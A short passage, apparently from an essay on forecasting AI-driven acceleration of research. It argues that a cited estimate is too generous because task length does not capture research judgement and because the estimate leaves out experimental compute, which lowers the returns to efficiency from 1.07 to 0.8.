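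Both estimates may be too generous. Tadepalli assumes that a model able to do tasks of a certain length can do every research task of that length or shorter. But Kirgis's agents could do all the engineering in a project and still not judge whether its results were any good, which has little to do with length. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute that experiments need. If we include it, using Ho and Whitfill's weights and growth rates for OpenAI, research effort has grown at about 1.15 a year rather than 0.86. The returns to efficiency then fall from 1.07 to 0.8, and the acceleration fades.
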